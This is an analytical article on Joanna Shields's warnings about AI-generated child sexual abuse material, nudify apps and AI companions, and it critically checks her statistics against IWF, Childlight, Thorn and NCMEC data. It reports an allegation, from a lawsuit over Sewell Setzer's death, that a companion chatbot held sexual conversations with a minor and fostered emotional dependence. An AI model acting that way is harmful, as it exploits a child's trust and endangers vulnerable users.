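# Joanna Shields on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-enabled exploitation

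## From child internet safety to first warnings about AI, 2014 to 2022

Joanna Shields, Baroness Shields, is an American-born technology executive and a Conservative member of the House of Lords. She campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children online, and in recent years she has warned that artificial intelligence makes it easier. Conference organisers and journalists seek her view because she has worked in both technology companies and government. She ran the social network Bebo and held senior posts at Google and Facebook, then became the prime minister's adviser on the digital economy in 2014 and minister for internet safety and security in 2015. She also founded WeProtect, which, according to Fortune's *AI's advances may improve the world* (2025), has helped to bring together more than 100 governments. From 2018 to 2023 she was chief executive of BenevolentAI, a London company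 that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. According to her own *About Joanna*, she was elected co-chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that promotes responsible use of the technology, in November 2020. She won the post twice, according to the World Economic Forum's *Joanna Shields*. Her authority comes from her experience in the industry and as an organiser. The figures in her speeches come from hotlines and police forces, and are reliable only if she has copied them correctly.

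### Terms, law and institutions

Child sexual abuse material means images or video showing the sexual abuse of a child. The term has replaced "child pornography" in professional use. Circulating the material causes further harm. *Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), from the US Department of Justice, describes victims who suffer for life from knowing that strangers can still find the images. Offenders also increasingly work at a distance. Grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually, and sextortion is blackmail that threatens to share a real or faked sexual image of the victim. The blackmailer may want money or more images, and often exploits the child's fear of getting into trouble at home or at school. In *Ending online child exploitation*, Julie Cordua of Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, says that recorded abuse has spread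 online for well over a decade, that grooming and sextortion rose during the last decade, and that generative AI is the newest addition to these harms.

AI-generated abuse material is child sexual abuse material made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it shows an identifiable child. There are three broad kinds. Some images are wholly synthetic and show a child who does not exist, though the model may have learned from photographs of real children. Others are ordinary photographs of real children that a nudify app or similar tool has turned into fake nude or sexual images. The rest come from models that offenders have adapted to a known victim, so a child rescued by police years ago can appear in new scenes of abuse.

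British law covered realistic fakes long before generative AI. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or distribute an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994 Parliament extended the act to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs however they were made, so using a computer instead of a camera is no defence.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the UK hotline whose analysts find, assess and help remove abuse material online. It compiles hashes, short codes that work as fingerprints, from confirmed images. Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Yahoo and Twitter agreed to use these hashes to find and remove copies on their own services, according to the UK government's *Securing children's safety in a digital world*. Hash matching recognises only images already on the list, which limits its use against newly generated AI material.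 WeProtect, which handles no images, brings governments, companies and charities together and gives countries a plan for organising their police, courts, victim care and industry rules.

### The maiden speech and the founding of WeProtect

Shields traces her concern to Bebo. In an interview for Crux's *Child safety leader sees not just Church's dark past, game-changing future* (2017) (which calls the site "Vivo"), she recalled that in the mid-2000s the company began to see adults grooming its young users for sexual exploitation, and suicides among those users. Tens of millions of children were on the platform. She came to think her industry had been "blinded by the light" of its own promise.

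In the summer of 2013, David Cameron, then prime minister, called internet companies together and asked them to put their best people on the problem of online child sexual abuse. That November, Britain and the United States agreed on a joint task force, and Cameron put Shields in charge of its technology side. Technical experts from 48 companies met the following spring to work on the sharing of abuse images and adults' sexual contact with children online. Shields dated this meeting to April 2014 in one speech and to May in another speech three weeks later.

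The earlier of those speeches was her first in the Lords, on 20 November 2014, in a debate for the 25th anniversary of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Shields (2014), in *UN Convention on the Rights of the Child*, asked companies to put safety first at every stage of design, so that what they make for children is "safe by design". This idea, now usually called safety by design, means building protections into a product before release instead of adding them after somebody reports harm. To show the scale of the problem, she cited 18,887 reports of child sexual exploitation to the UK's Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre in 2012-13, and 17.3 million suspected images and videos that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) reviewed in 2011, nearly 4,000% more than in 2007. The American figure counts files, and it rises with better reporting as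 well as with more abuse.

Shields did not yet want new laws. "This isn't about more laws or more regulation," she told delegates at WeProtect's first summit, in London that December (Shields, 2014, *#WeProtect Children Online Global Summit*). She argued that governments reach for rules and companies send lobbyists to resist them, so it would be better to ask engineers for solutions. Those shown at the summit included a tool, conceived by IBM, Getty Images and others, that used facial recognition and web crawling to help police identify victims. Dell and Visa Europe had a system to score the risk of a young person's online contacts, and Microsoft was developing a way for young people to report and block sexual images of themselves.

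Shields reported in *Baroness Shields speaks at United Nations launch* that a second summit, in Abu Dhabi in November 2015, brought the number of countries to 63. Meanwhile, the United States and the European Union had been leading a parallel body, the Global Alliance against Child Sexual Abuse Online. In November 2016, Shields announced in *Baroness Shields' speech at INTERPOL Specialists Group meeting* that the two had just merged into what is now the WeProtect Global Alliance, with 70 countries between them. She credited a WeProtect-funded project in Guatemala with breaking up two exploitation networks and with 28 prosecutions. Shields usually says that she founded WeProtect, and an Australian minister called her its founder in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Address, Global Summit, Addis Ababa, Ethiopia*. In the Lords in 2017, she described it as "founded and funded by the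 UK". Both descriptions are fair, since she set it up while working for the government.

By late 2017, three years of voluntary cooperation had changed Shields's mind about regulation. In the Lords on 7 November, Shields (2017) endorsed a committee's finding that "self-regulation by industry is failing" and said that the time for talking about safety by design had passed. She complained that government and industry acknowledged wrongs and demanded change only after children had been hurt. She later named this pattern post-harm regulation and applied the term to AI.

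### The 2020 argument over scanning messages

In October 2020 Shields took up a narrower cause, the voluntary scanning of users' messages for known abuse images. Many companies did this, most notably with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, but European Union law was about to put the practice in doubt. The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and from 21 December 2020 a new telecoms law, the European Electronic Communications Code, would extend that protection to messaging apps and webmail. In a proposal of 10 September, the European Commission explained that the directive contains no explicit legal basis for voluntary scanning, so those services could continue scanning only where a member state had passed a suitable law. The Commission proposed a temporary exception for the whole Union.

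Shields (2020) urged the European Parliament to approve the exception. She granted that any exception needed care, "to protect the privacy of all citizens", but argued that this one only allowed existing practice to continue, and that its expiry in 2025 left time to work out proper safeguards. Her best point was that every further copy of an image exposes the child in it again, and that "child victims have a right to privacy too".

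Some of her supporting facts are less reliable. She wrote that NCMEC's reports for 2019 included 45 million pieces of abuse material. Four months earlier, *The state of the digital world today*, her speech to a United Nations meeting, had put the 2019 total at 70 million, nearly 50 percent more than in 2018. That would make the 2018 total about 47 million, so the figure in the October article is probably a year out of date. She also wrote that many jurisdictions legally require companies to use such tools. American law requires companies to report abuse material they find, but not to search for it, and the scanning at issue in Brussels was also voluntary.

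The privacy objection came from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own watchdog, in its *Opinion on the proposal for temporary derogations from Directive 2002/58/EC* (10 November 2020). A system that searches messages for abuse images has to examine those of people who are not suspected of anything. The EDPS saw the same issue in any scheme that enlists private companies for law enforcement, and warned that the exception "will inevitably serve as a precedent for future legislation in this field", a passage quoted by GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology. It opposed the exception until lawmakers had written in the safeguards. At a seminar in January 2021, the EDPS (2021) summarized what was missing, including clarity about who oversees the databases of known images, and said the exception should last no longer than two years.

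Shields wanted the exception first and the safeguards added during its term, whereas the EDPS wanted the safeguards first. Her argument that the exception merely preserved current practice does not answer the EDPS's objection, because the legality of that practice was in dispute. It does show what a delay would disrupt, and the exception was delayed. The new rules took effect in December without it, which left companies with "significant ambiguity", according to the WeProtect Global Alliance's *Briefing on the future of digital tools to detect child sexual exploitation* (2021). Jacques (2020), in *IWF condemns new EU ePrivacy rules as 'a free pass'*, reported that the IWF called the rules "a free pass" for predators and applauded Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo for standing by their efforts anyway. The exception came into force on 2 August 2021, according to *ePrivacy*, a briefing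 by the law firm Arthur Cox. It was to run for three years, longer than the EDPS had wanted and shorter than the Commission had asked for. When the Commission later sought two more years, the EDPS objected again in *Preserving the confidentiality of communications is essential to fundamental rights*.

### The 2022 essay on AI and the metaverse

Up to this point Shields had treated technology as the place where abuse happens and as a means of stopping it. She first wrote at any length about AI as a danger to children after WeProtect's Brussels summit of 1 and 2 June 2022. In *Protecting tomorrow's children in the AI digital revolution*, she argued that AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds entered through a headset or screen) would repeat the safety failures of the existing internet and help "new and deadlier threats to emerge". She thought this was certain if companies released them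 without robust regulation, as they had the internet. Although she had told the 2014 summit that more laws were not the answer, she now held up the EU's proposals and the UK's Online Safety Bill as examples for other countries.

Shields argued that the internet had become more dangerous for children than ever, citing a 64% rise between 2020 and 2021 in the URLs the IWF found that contained, linked to or advertised child sexual abuse imagery. The percentage matches the IWF's counts of 153,383 URLs in 2020 and 252,194 in 2021. But a URL may hold one image or thousands, and the count depends on how hard the IWF's analysts search as well as how much material exists. The rise, which was unrelated to AI, is good evidence that the IWF was finding far more material, but weaker evidence that the average child was in greater danger.

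Two of her examples of the coming threat involve sexual harm in virtual reality. A BBC investigation found adults simulating sex in virtual rooms while children were present, and Nina Jane Patel, co-founder of the company Kabuni, said that a user can experience a virtual gang rape. Two other examples involve AI but not sexual harm. Surveillance systems monitor pupils in American high schools, and a Chinese primary school tested an AI-assisted headset that read pupils' brainwaves to check that they were paying attention. After discussing the headset, she turned to "neurorights", protections for a person's brain data and mental activity, and called for laws to stop "bad actors" and child predators from abusing neurotechnology. This speculative remark is the only one that connects AI with sexual harm.

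She does not mention synthetic abuse images in the essay. The date only partly explains the omission. Image generators that anyone could download and run at home spread only later that summer, but nudify apps had been in the news since 2019. She expected AI to monitor children and influence how they think, but did not foresee its use to make the abuse images that the IWF was counting a year later.

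### "More than a decade" of warnings

In November 2025 Shields wrote that she had warned for "more than a decade" that "AI was steadily creeping into the products, apps, and games children use". Taken literally, this means her first warnings came before November 2015.

Her speeches from that period do not support that claim. In November and December 2014 she spoke of grooming, abuse images and blackmail, and the closest she came to discussing AI was recommending the facial recognition tool. In November 2016, as minister, Shields said in *An Internet for Children and Young People* that a government council was looking at whether "new and emerging technology" would affect children's safety, but she did not name any. She came a little closer in her 2017 speech in the Lords, where she worried that companies could collect, analyse and sell data on children's interests and moods. The systems she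 now criticises rely on such data, but she did not speak of AI.

The earliest warning about AI and children in Shields's published texts probably dates from 2018, soon after she joined BenevolentAI. That June she gave a speech about AI to a technology conference, published as *Baroness Shields' Opening Keynote Address to CognitionX*, which covered bias, accountability and who decides what counts as a good outcome, but not children's safety. The warning comes in a second, undated speech, to faith leaders, which follows the first without a break on her website. In it she said that AI "is already interacting with children in their daily lives through Siri, Alexa, Spotify, Netflix", and that society must get ahead of the next wave. She probably gave this speech at a two-day interfaith forum on child dignity that opened in Abu Dhabi on 19 November 2018, since she addressed her audience as a gathering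 of faith leaders and spoke of the "next two days". AETOS Wire's *Abu Dhabi to Host Interfaith Alliance For Safer Communities* (2018) announced the forum.

That makes seven years of warnings about AI and children, based on a few sentences, or about three and a half if the count starts with the 2022 essay. Her June and October 2020 texts contain nothing about AI as a threat to children. She may well have said more in meetings and interviews that nobody transcribed, but the only earlier warning she points to in the 2025 essay is a short film from the year before. She has warned about children and the internet for more than a decade, starting with the maiden speech. None of her texts from 2014 to 2022 mentions AI-made images, but AI's role in sexual exploitation had become a main theme by her December 2024 keynote (Shields, 2024, *WeProtect Global Alliance Abu Dhabi Summit*).

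## Shields's warnings about generative AI, December 2024 to February 2026

On 4 December 2024 Shields gave the keynote at WeProtect's summit in Abu Dhabi, ten years after its first summit in London. She began with the number of victims, then discussed the recommendation algorithms that choose what children see, AI companions, AI-generated abuse material and sextortion, and then what companies, governments and police should do. Fewer than 100 of the speech's roughly 1,500 words were about AI-generated abuse material. She spent more than twice as many on the algorithms, and more than twice as many on AI companions.

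### 300 million children a year

Shields said that about 570 children would become victims of online sexual exploitation in the time it took her to give the address, 822,000 by the end of the day and over 300 million in a year. Three hundred million a year is about 822,000 a day, but 570 is the number per minute. A speech of this length lasts about ten minutes, so by her own arithmetic the first figure should have been about 5,700.

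The figure of 300 million children comes from *Into the Light* (2024), an index of child sexual exploitation by Childlight, a data institute at the University of Edinburgh. In its press release, *Over 300 million children a year are victims of online sexual exploitation* (2024), Childlight estimated that 12.6% of the world's children, or 302 million, had experienced the non-consensual taking or sharing of sexual images, or unwanted exposure to them, in the past year. Its estimate for online solicitation was 12.5%, or 300 million.

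These estimates of prevalence give the share of children who had the experience at least once in the year. They do not show how often it happened to each child, or how many experienced it for the first time. A girl who receives unwanted sexual messages at 13, 14 and 15 is counted in all three years, although she first became a victim at 13. The journal version of the research, *Prevalence estimates and nature of online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (Fry, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how much repetition there may be. It puts overall prevalence at 8.1% for the past year and 16.6% for the whole of childhood. If a different 8.1% of children became victims each year, the childhood figure would pass 16.6% within three years. The comparison is rough, since the childhood estimate rests on only two studies, but it shows that 822,000 cannot be the daily number of new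 victims. Childlight made the same conversion in its release, which cited ten cases per second.

The categories are also broader than "victims of online sexual exploitation" suggests. Solicitation includes unwanted sexual talk from other children, and the image category includes unwanted exposure to pornography. Sir Bernard Silverman, the statistician who audited the index, pointed out that it combines incidents of varying severity. Fry and colleagues define online sexual exploitation more narrowly, as sexual acts or images exchanged for money, gifts, shelter or affection, and report a past-year prevalence of 4.7%.

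Shields was right that the number of children affected is enormous, but "over 300 million" sounds more exact than the evidence allows. The 8.1% comes from 15 studies that asked about at least three types of abuse. Applied to the roughly 2.4 billion children implied by Childlight's percentages, it gives about 190 million, with a confidence interval from just under 120 million to just over 310 million. In June 2026, Childlight's *One in four children face technology-facilitated sexual exploitation and abuse* (2026) lowered the institute's estimate for solicitation to nearly 7%. The drop is more likely to reflect a larger pool of studies than a near-halving of the problem in two years. From its own surveys of about 21,000 internet users aged 12 to 17, UNICEF estimated that one in five had suffered online sexual exploitation or abuse in a single year, or 20 million children in 21 countries, according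 to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social media*.

The 300 million figure draws on studies carried out between 2006 and 2021, before the current image generators existed, so it is not a count of abuse involving generative AI. Shields did not claim otherwise in Abu Dhabi, but others have since conflated the two subjects. Tech Show London, a trade show where she spoke in 2025, followed the figure in its *Mainstage 2025* (2025) with the statement that AI "is amplifying the scale, speed, and sophistication of these crimes". Even a Childlight speaker, Zoe Lambourne, presented it in February 2026 as a figure for 2024, alongside statistics on AI-generated material, according to Outlook India's *AI India Impact Summit* (2026).

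### Webpages, not images

Shields next cited the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) report for 2023, saying that 92% of the images in it were "self-generated", the IWF's label for images taken with no abuser physically present, often after someone has groomed, tricked or coerced the child. The 92% actually refers to webpages. Analysts found such imagery on 254,070 of 275,652 webpages, according to the IWF's *Under sixes manipulated into 'disturbing' sexual abuse while playing alone online* (2024). Pages hold very different numbers of images, as the IWF's *Reports analysis* notes, so the share of pages does not give the share of images. The headline of the IWF's *More than 90% of child sexual abuse images on internet are 'self-generated'* (2024) contains the same error, although the article beneath it counts websites.

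Her statement that children as young as three appear in this material is correct. The IWF found 2,401 self-generated images and videos of children aged three to six in 2023, 91% of them of girls. It called that year the most extreme on record because the number of pages showing the most severe category of abuse rose by 22%, to 62,652. Shields concluded that "millions of children" are being exploited in their own homes. That may be true, but the IWF counts pages and files, so its figures cannot be used to work out how many children are in them. The figures also don't concern AI, because the IWF uses "self-generated" for imagery of real children in front of real cameras.

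### Algorithms and the death of Sewell Setzer

Shields did bring in AI with her next subject, the recommendation algorithms of social media. She argued that these systems promote whatever holds a child's attention, so a child who lingers on content about self-harm, or with "subtle grooming elements", receives more of it and comes to find it normal. Her statistics were about how much children use social media. She said that one in three children aged five to seven is on it. This resembles the result of a British survey by the regulator Ofcom, in which 32% of parents of children that age said their child uses social media independently. The mechanism she described is plausible, but she gave no evidence that recommendations lead children to sexual abuse.

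She then turned to what she called "entirely new forms of AI-enabled exploitation", by which she meant that a system without empathy can take advantage of a child's trust. Her example was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American who, she said, believed he had a deep emotional connection with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide after months of compulsive use, according to 9colonne's *Pope Leo XIV calls for stronger protection of minors*. Shields's account of the case included nothing sexual. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, had alleged in a 2024 lawsuit against the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, that the chatbot also engaged her son in sexual conversations. Shields left out this allegation, although it is the part of the case closest to the summit's subject.

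Shields cited research by Project Liberty, an American organisation that campaigns for a better internet, to show that Setzer was not an isolated case. Nearly half of the teenagers surveyed used AI tools several times a week, and 70% considered romantic relationships with AI unacceptable. The 70% is mildly reassuring, and while the figures show that use is common, they do not measure how often it leads to dependence.

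### What the keynote said about abuse imagery

Shields turned to AI-generated abuse material only at this point, and offered three pieces of evidence. The strongest was that one in ten 9- to 17-year-olds knows a peer who has used AI to make explicit images of other children. The figure comes from Thorn's *1 in 10 Minors Say Peers Have Used AI to Generate Nudes* (2024), based on a survey of 1,040 young people in the United States, a limit that Shields did not mention. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers who...* (2024), 11% said in November 2023 that they knew of friends or classmates who had done this, 10% declined to answer and about 80% said they knew of nobody. Because a whole year group can know about the same boy with a nudify app, the survey measures how widely such cases are known, not how many children make the images or appear in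 them.

Her second claim was that police in half of the surveyed countries had encountered AI-generated abuse material. She did not name the survey, so listeners could not know which countries took part or whether a typical force had seen one image or ten thousand. She also said that Stanford researchers, whom she did not name, had warned that if police catalogued 5,000 new AI-generated images in a day, another 5,000 would appear the next. As she worded it, this is a sound hypothetical illustration of the limits of hash matching, but people could easily misremember it as a finding that offenders produce 5,000 images a day.

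In the passage on sextortion, Shields described international networks that persuade children to send explicit images and then blackmail them for more, and said that some victims had taken their own lives. She gave no figures there and did not mention AI. In Thorn's survey, 6% of the young people said they had been victims of sextortion, whether or not AI was involved.

### *Protect Us* and the nudify apps

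The delegates in Abu Dhabi had just watched *Protect Us*, a 17-minute film entirely about AI that Shields wrote and produced. According to WeProtect Global Alliance's *'Protect Us' film communications toolkit*, the film uses actors' voices to recount real cases in three scenarios: sextortion, AI chatbots, and deepfakes made by "nudification". WeProtect released it to the public at the DLD technology conference in Munich on 17 January 2025.

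In the accompanying press release, WeProtect Global Alliance's *New film exposes AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* (2025), Shields said that predators use generative AI to groom children and create convincing fake sexual images of them. This was more direct than anything in the keynote. But the first statistic in the release is again Childlight's 300 million, now described as the number of victims "last year". When the film won a charity film award in May 2026, Shields said that she had made it because "the scale of AI-enabled child abuse is staggering", according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *'Protect Us' film wins prestigious award for international impact* (2026). Childlight's figure cannot support that statement. The evidence has to come from counts of the AI-generated material itself.

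At the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in London on 6 May 2025, Shields focused on nudify apps. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI's advances may improve the world, but without the right protections*, reported that she said three in ten children had either experienced this or knew someone who had. Her figure five months earlier was one in ten, but it covered children who knew somebody who made such images, so the two figures cannot show a threefold rise.

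She gave no source for the three in ten, and the obvious candidate surveys found lower figures. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, conducted in autumn 2024. Among those under 18, 6% said they had been victims and 12% personally knew a victim. Even if the two groups did not overlap, they would total 18%. Counting everyone who knew a person involved in any way, including those who made or shared the images, raises the maximum to 22%. In Britain, Internet Matters (2024) found that 25% of vulnerable children and 11% of others had some experience of a nude deepfake, which could mean only that they had seen one online.

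One number in Thorn's report does match, the 31% of surveyed teenagers who had heard the term "deepfake nudes". Shields, or the reporter paraphrasing her, may have confused these teenagers with victims. That is a guess, and she may have had another survey in mind. Until that survey is found, the safer figure is that 6% of American teenagers have been victims.

Her description of how offenders use the apps for blackmail is also a little confused. She said that offenders use them in sextortion cases by "enticing young people to upload an image of themselves, a sexually explicit image", after gaining their trust. But an offender who has a real explicit image does not need a nudify app. The app changes the crime because the blackmailer can use an ordinary photograph from a school website or social media profile, without ever having spoken to the child. Thorn describes sextortion with fabricated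 images of this kind.

### From forged likenesses to simulated intimacy

Shields made this point at the Vatican in November 2025, at a meeting on child dignity and AI organised by Fondazione Child, an Italian foundation, with the Child Dignity Alliance. She said that children "who have never taken a nude image of themselves" were finding fake likenesses of themselves spread as a means of abuse (Shields, in *Putting Humanity First in the AI Era*). This is her clearest statement about AI-generated imagery. It also implies, though she did not say so, that the long-standing advice to children not to send intimate pictures does not protect a child whose picture somebody else has altered.

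Still, it is one sentence in a speech mostly about faith and conscience, and it follows a passage on children who seek companionship from machines. Shields's later essay, *A Decade of Warnings. Now the World Is Finally Listening*, again discusses AI companions first, then gives synthetic sexual imagery one sentence before turning to recommendation systems.

By the time Shields spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026, AI companionship had become her main argument. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Safeguarding Children with Responsible AI* (2026), she said that social media connects a child to other people, whereas AI is "a one-to-one adaptive interaction" that becomes part of how the child learns and forms a sense of self. She described a system that imitates care and is always available. When a model tells a child that it cares, she said, "that's not conscience,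 that's code", but it can feel real to the child, and children cannot reliably tell human connection from the artificial kind. She listed the results as emotional dependency, manipulation, "deep fake abuse" and, in some cases, devastating loss. Her opening remarks now mentioned abuse imagery only in that brief reference to deepfakes, though she later spoke of a recent "deepfake crisis" that had led several countries to legislate.

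Her weakest premise concerns what children can distinguish. She cited no research for it and applied it to all children, though a six-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differ greatly. Her argument may not need the premise, because a teenager can know that a chatbot is a program and still depend on it.

She has also been inconsistent about who is to blame. In the November essay she described companions as "engineered to simulate intimacy" and said that none of the harm was incidental, because companies profit from the time children spend. In Delhi she said that AI was producing this intimacy "inadvertently". The difference matters because developers should be glad to correct an accident, but have a reason not to if it earns them money.

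### Chatbots and sexual exploitation

Shields discusses AI companions and child sexual abuse together. A companion that flatters a child, remembers what the child says and is always available can win the child's trust much as a groomer does. But a groomer wants something from the child. Emotional dependence on a machine can be dangerous, even fatal, without any sexual exploitation, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

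Shields and her allies have offered little evidence that offenders use chatbots on children. In the press release for *Protect Us*, WeProtect Global Alliance said that predators use chatbots that imitate children to speed up grooming, but it gave no case, count or source there. The film's chatbot scenario draws on a real case, which shows that such harm can happen but not how often. Garcia's lawsuit alleges a different danger, in which a commercial companion chatbot holds sexual conversations with a minor without an offender directing it. The lawsuit provides the most direct link between the companions Shields warns about and sexual harm, but it rests on an allegation about one boy.

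Surveys so far provide more evidence about reliance on AI. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. Two-thirds had used AI chatbots or companions, and 29% had used them for private matters such as romantic feelings or sexual health. Of those who had been through an online sexual interaction, 15% asked an AI tool for advice afterwards. The quality of the answers these children received is important, but the finding does not suggest that AI led them into harm.

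## What the Internet Watch Foundation and WeProtect found, 2023 to 2026

The IWF began monitoring AI-generated abuse material in early 2023. Its counts are the most direct way to check what Shields said about imagery, but they use several units that journalists tend to mix up.

### What the IWF counts

A report to the IWF normally concerns a single webpage, which may hold one criminal image or thousands, according to the IWF's *Types of Reports*. The IWF counts images and videos separately, as files. *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that changing one pixel gives a file a new hash, so the IWF treats it as a different image. Two hundred near-identical pictures of one child can therefore count as two hundred images, and an hour-long film counts as one video.

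Analysts record a file as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests it is, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, which covers 2024. They record a convincing fake as a photograph if it lacks such clues. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, writes in its *Harm without limits* (2026) that experts can often tell an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know the scene never happened. The count of AI-generated files is therefore a minimum, and it will probably miss more as the fakes improve.

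Seventeen analysts respond to reports and search for material themselves, so the totals also depend on where they look and don't come from a random sample of the internet.

### One forum, studied twice

The IWF's first AI study, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), examined a single dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and confirmed 2,562 as realistic abuse images and another 416 as illegal non-photographic images, such as drawings. The study showed that offenders were already making this material in large numbers. Its figures don't show how common the material is elsewhere, because they come from a forum where offenders gather and cover only the images analysts chose to assess.

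The IWF returned to the forum for an update in July 2024 and found more than 3,500 new criminal images. *Harm without limits* reports that 90% of the AI images the IWF assessed there in 2024 were realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs. The update also recorded the first fully synthetic videos, which flickered and jerked too much to pass for real footage. The IWF does not include these forum studies in its annual report counts.

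### The annual counts

In 2023 the IWF confirmed 51 reports containing AI-generated material, 42 of which included realistic images.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All confirmed reports | 291,273 | 311,610 |
| Reports with realistic AI material | 193 | 491 |
| All criminal images and videos | 729,696 | 512,980 |
| Realistic AI images | 7,050 | 4,586 |
| Realistic AI videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| AI share of criminal images and videos | 1.0% | 1.6% |

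The overall totals for 2024 come from the *IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2024*. The 2025 total for all imagery is the sum of the 449,298 images in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and the 63,682 videos in its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

The number of realistic AI files rose by 14% in 2025, to 8,029. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, called this a surge, and the IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) referred to record levels. But the number of still images fell by about 35%, so videos accounted for the whole increase. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the organisation's analysts have the impression that offenders moved from stills to video as better software became available, though the IWF does not record this. More of the AI stills may also have been mistaken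 for photographs.

The number of AI-generated stills rose again in the first half of 2026, when the IWF confirmed 6,310, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. They included images of children under two, according to the IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*. The headline 40% rise compares six months with the whole of 2025 and uses a 2025 total of 4,512. With the 4,586 in the annual data, the rise is 38%. Although 2025 was a low year for stills, the half-year figure is also already about nine-tenths of the full-year total for 2024, so the growth is still steep. The release gave no figure for videos.

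AI-generated material remains a small part of what the IWF finds, making up 1% of criminal images and 5.4% of criminal videos in 2025. Its overall share rose partly because the total number of criminal files fell by 30%. That total depends on how many files the assessors review as well as how many exist.

The IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026) exaggerated in saying that AI videos "fuel" the record amount of abuse material online. Confirmed reports of all kinds rose by 20,337 in 2025, and reports with realistic AI material accounted for 298 of that increase, or about 1.5%.

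### Severity, and who appears in the images

British sentencing guidelines divide abuse imagery into three categories. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal and sadism, Category B covers non-penetrative activity, and Category C covers other indecent images. In 2025 the IWF placed 65% of AI videos in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. For still images, the figures were 23% and 15%.

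The IWF concludes that AI is making the material more extreme. The comparison with other imagery supports this, but the change over time is less clear. In 2024, when nearly all the AI material was stills, 39% of it was in Category A, according to the charity Safeline. For 2025, the share across stills and videos combined was about 41%. Extreme content seems to have moved from stills into video, with little change in its overall share. Among videos, the Category A share fell during 2025. It was 78% in the first six months (1,006 of 1,286), according to a July release from the Internet Watch Foundation (2025). The full-year total of 2,233 Category A videos implies about 57% for the second half.

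Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated stills in 2025. The figure for imagery not made with AI was 77%, according to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*, a summary from the British police's online safety programme. The 97% covers only stills, since the IWF does not record the sex of children in videos. It also counts appearances, so one girl may be counted hundreds of times. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss, and it fits the school cases in which boys used nudify apps on girls in their class.

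Children who look 7 to 10 are the largest group in AI stills, at 44%, whereas 11- to 13-year-olds are the largest group in other imagery. The IWF suggests that some generators may not reproduce the signs of early puberty well. If so, the ages partly reflect the software's limits rather than what offenders want.

### More material, or better detection?

A sceptic could attribute much of the rise to better searching. The IWF had no AI counts before 2023, its analysts have since learned where to look, and it says the video total depends partly on where they search and what the public reports. Finding a few large collections can also change a year's total, since the 193 reports of 2024 contained 7,063 realistic files, about 37 each.

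The videos are the best evidence that the growth is real and not just a result of more searching. According to the IWF, the first ones it saw, in early 2024, put a known victim's face on an adult in existing pornography, and the first fully synthetic one was more like a choppy series of photographs than a film. More searching in 2023 could not have found thousands of realistic synthetic videos, because offenders did not yet have the means to make them. The rate of growth is unknown, because labelling errors lower the count and the IWF cannot see what offenders keep on their own computers or exchange over encrypted networks. The IWF correctly calculated a 26,385% increase in videos, but from a base of 13.

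### WeProtect's threat assessments

WeProtect's *Global Threat Assessment* mainly synthesises published research and data from other organisations. The 2023 edition warned that offenders' use of generative AI had been growing since the start of that year. Its figure for scale came from Thorn, which had found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the offender communities it sampled.

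The new measurement in that edition came from Crisp, a company that monitors online risks, which found that conversations on social gaming platforms took 45 minutes on average to become high-risk grooming, and 19 seconds in the fastest case. This finding is about how quickly people groom children, with no AI involved. The figures on financial sextortion came from NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, which counted 139 reports in 2021 and more than 10,000 in 2022. Most of that rise came before generative AI was in wide use, so blackmailers evidently did not need it.

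The 2025 edition is mostly about prevention. For the amount of AI-generated material, it also relies on organisations that receive reports, such as NCMEC and the IWF. When WeProtect and the IWF give the same figure for the growth of this material, it is therefore a single piece of evidence.

### Childlight's 1,325%

Childlight's figure for the growth of AI-generated abuse material, 1,325% between 2023 and 2024, also comes from NCMEC data. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024, which gives an increase of 1,325%. Because both counts are rounded, the actual increase in reports could be anywhere from about 1,300% to 1,350%.

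The percentage measures the rise in reports, and one report may contain many files. NCMEC's category covers any report connected with generative AI, including failed attempts to make an image. The IWF's count of AI-related reports rose by 380% over the same period. The two organisations use different sources and definitions, and both saw a sharp rise, but neither percentage measures the growth of the material itself. The 67,000 reports were about 0.3% of the 20.5 million that NCMEC received in 2024.

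NCMEC's figures for 2025 are much larger and harder to interpret. It received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the total for 2025 had passed one million, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had been checking the data it collected to train its AI models for known abuse images. These reports therefore mostly concern existing photographs in that data, and don't measure how many new images people made with AI. Amazon also said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, which produced many false positives.

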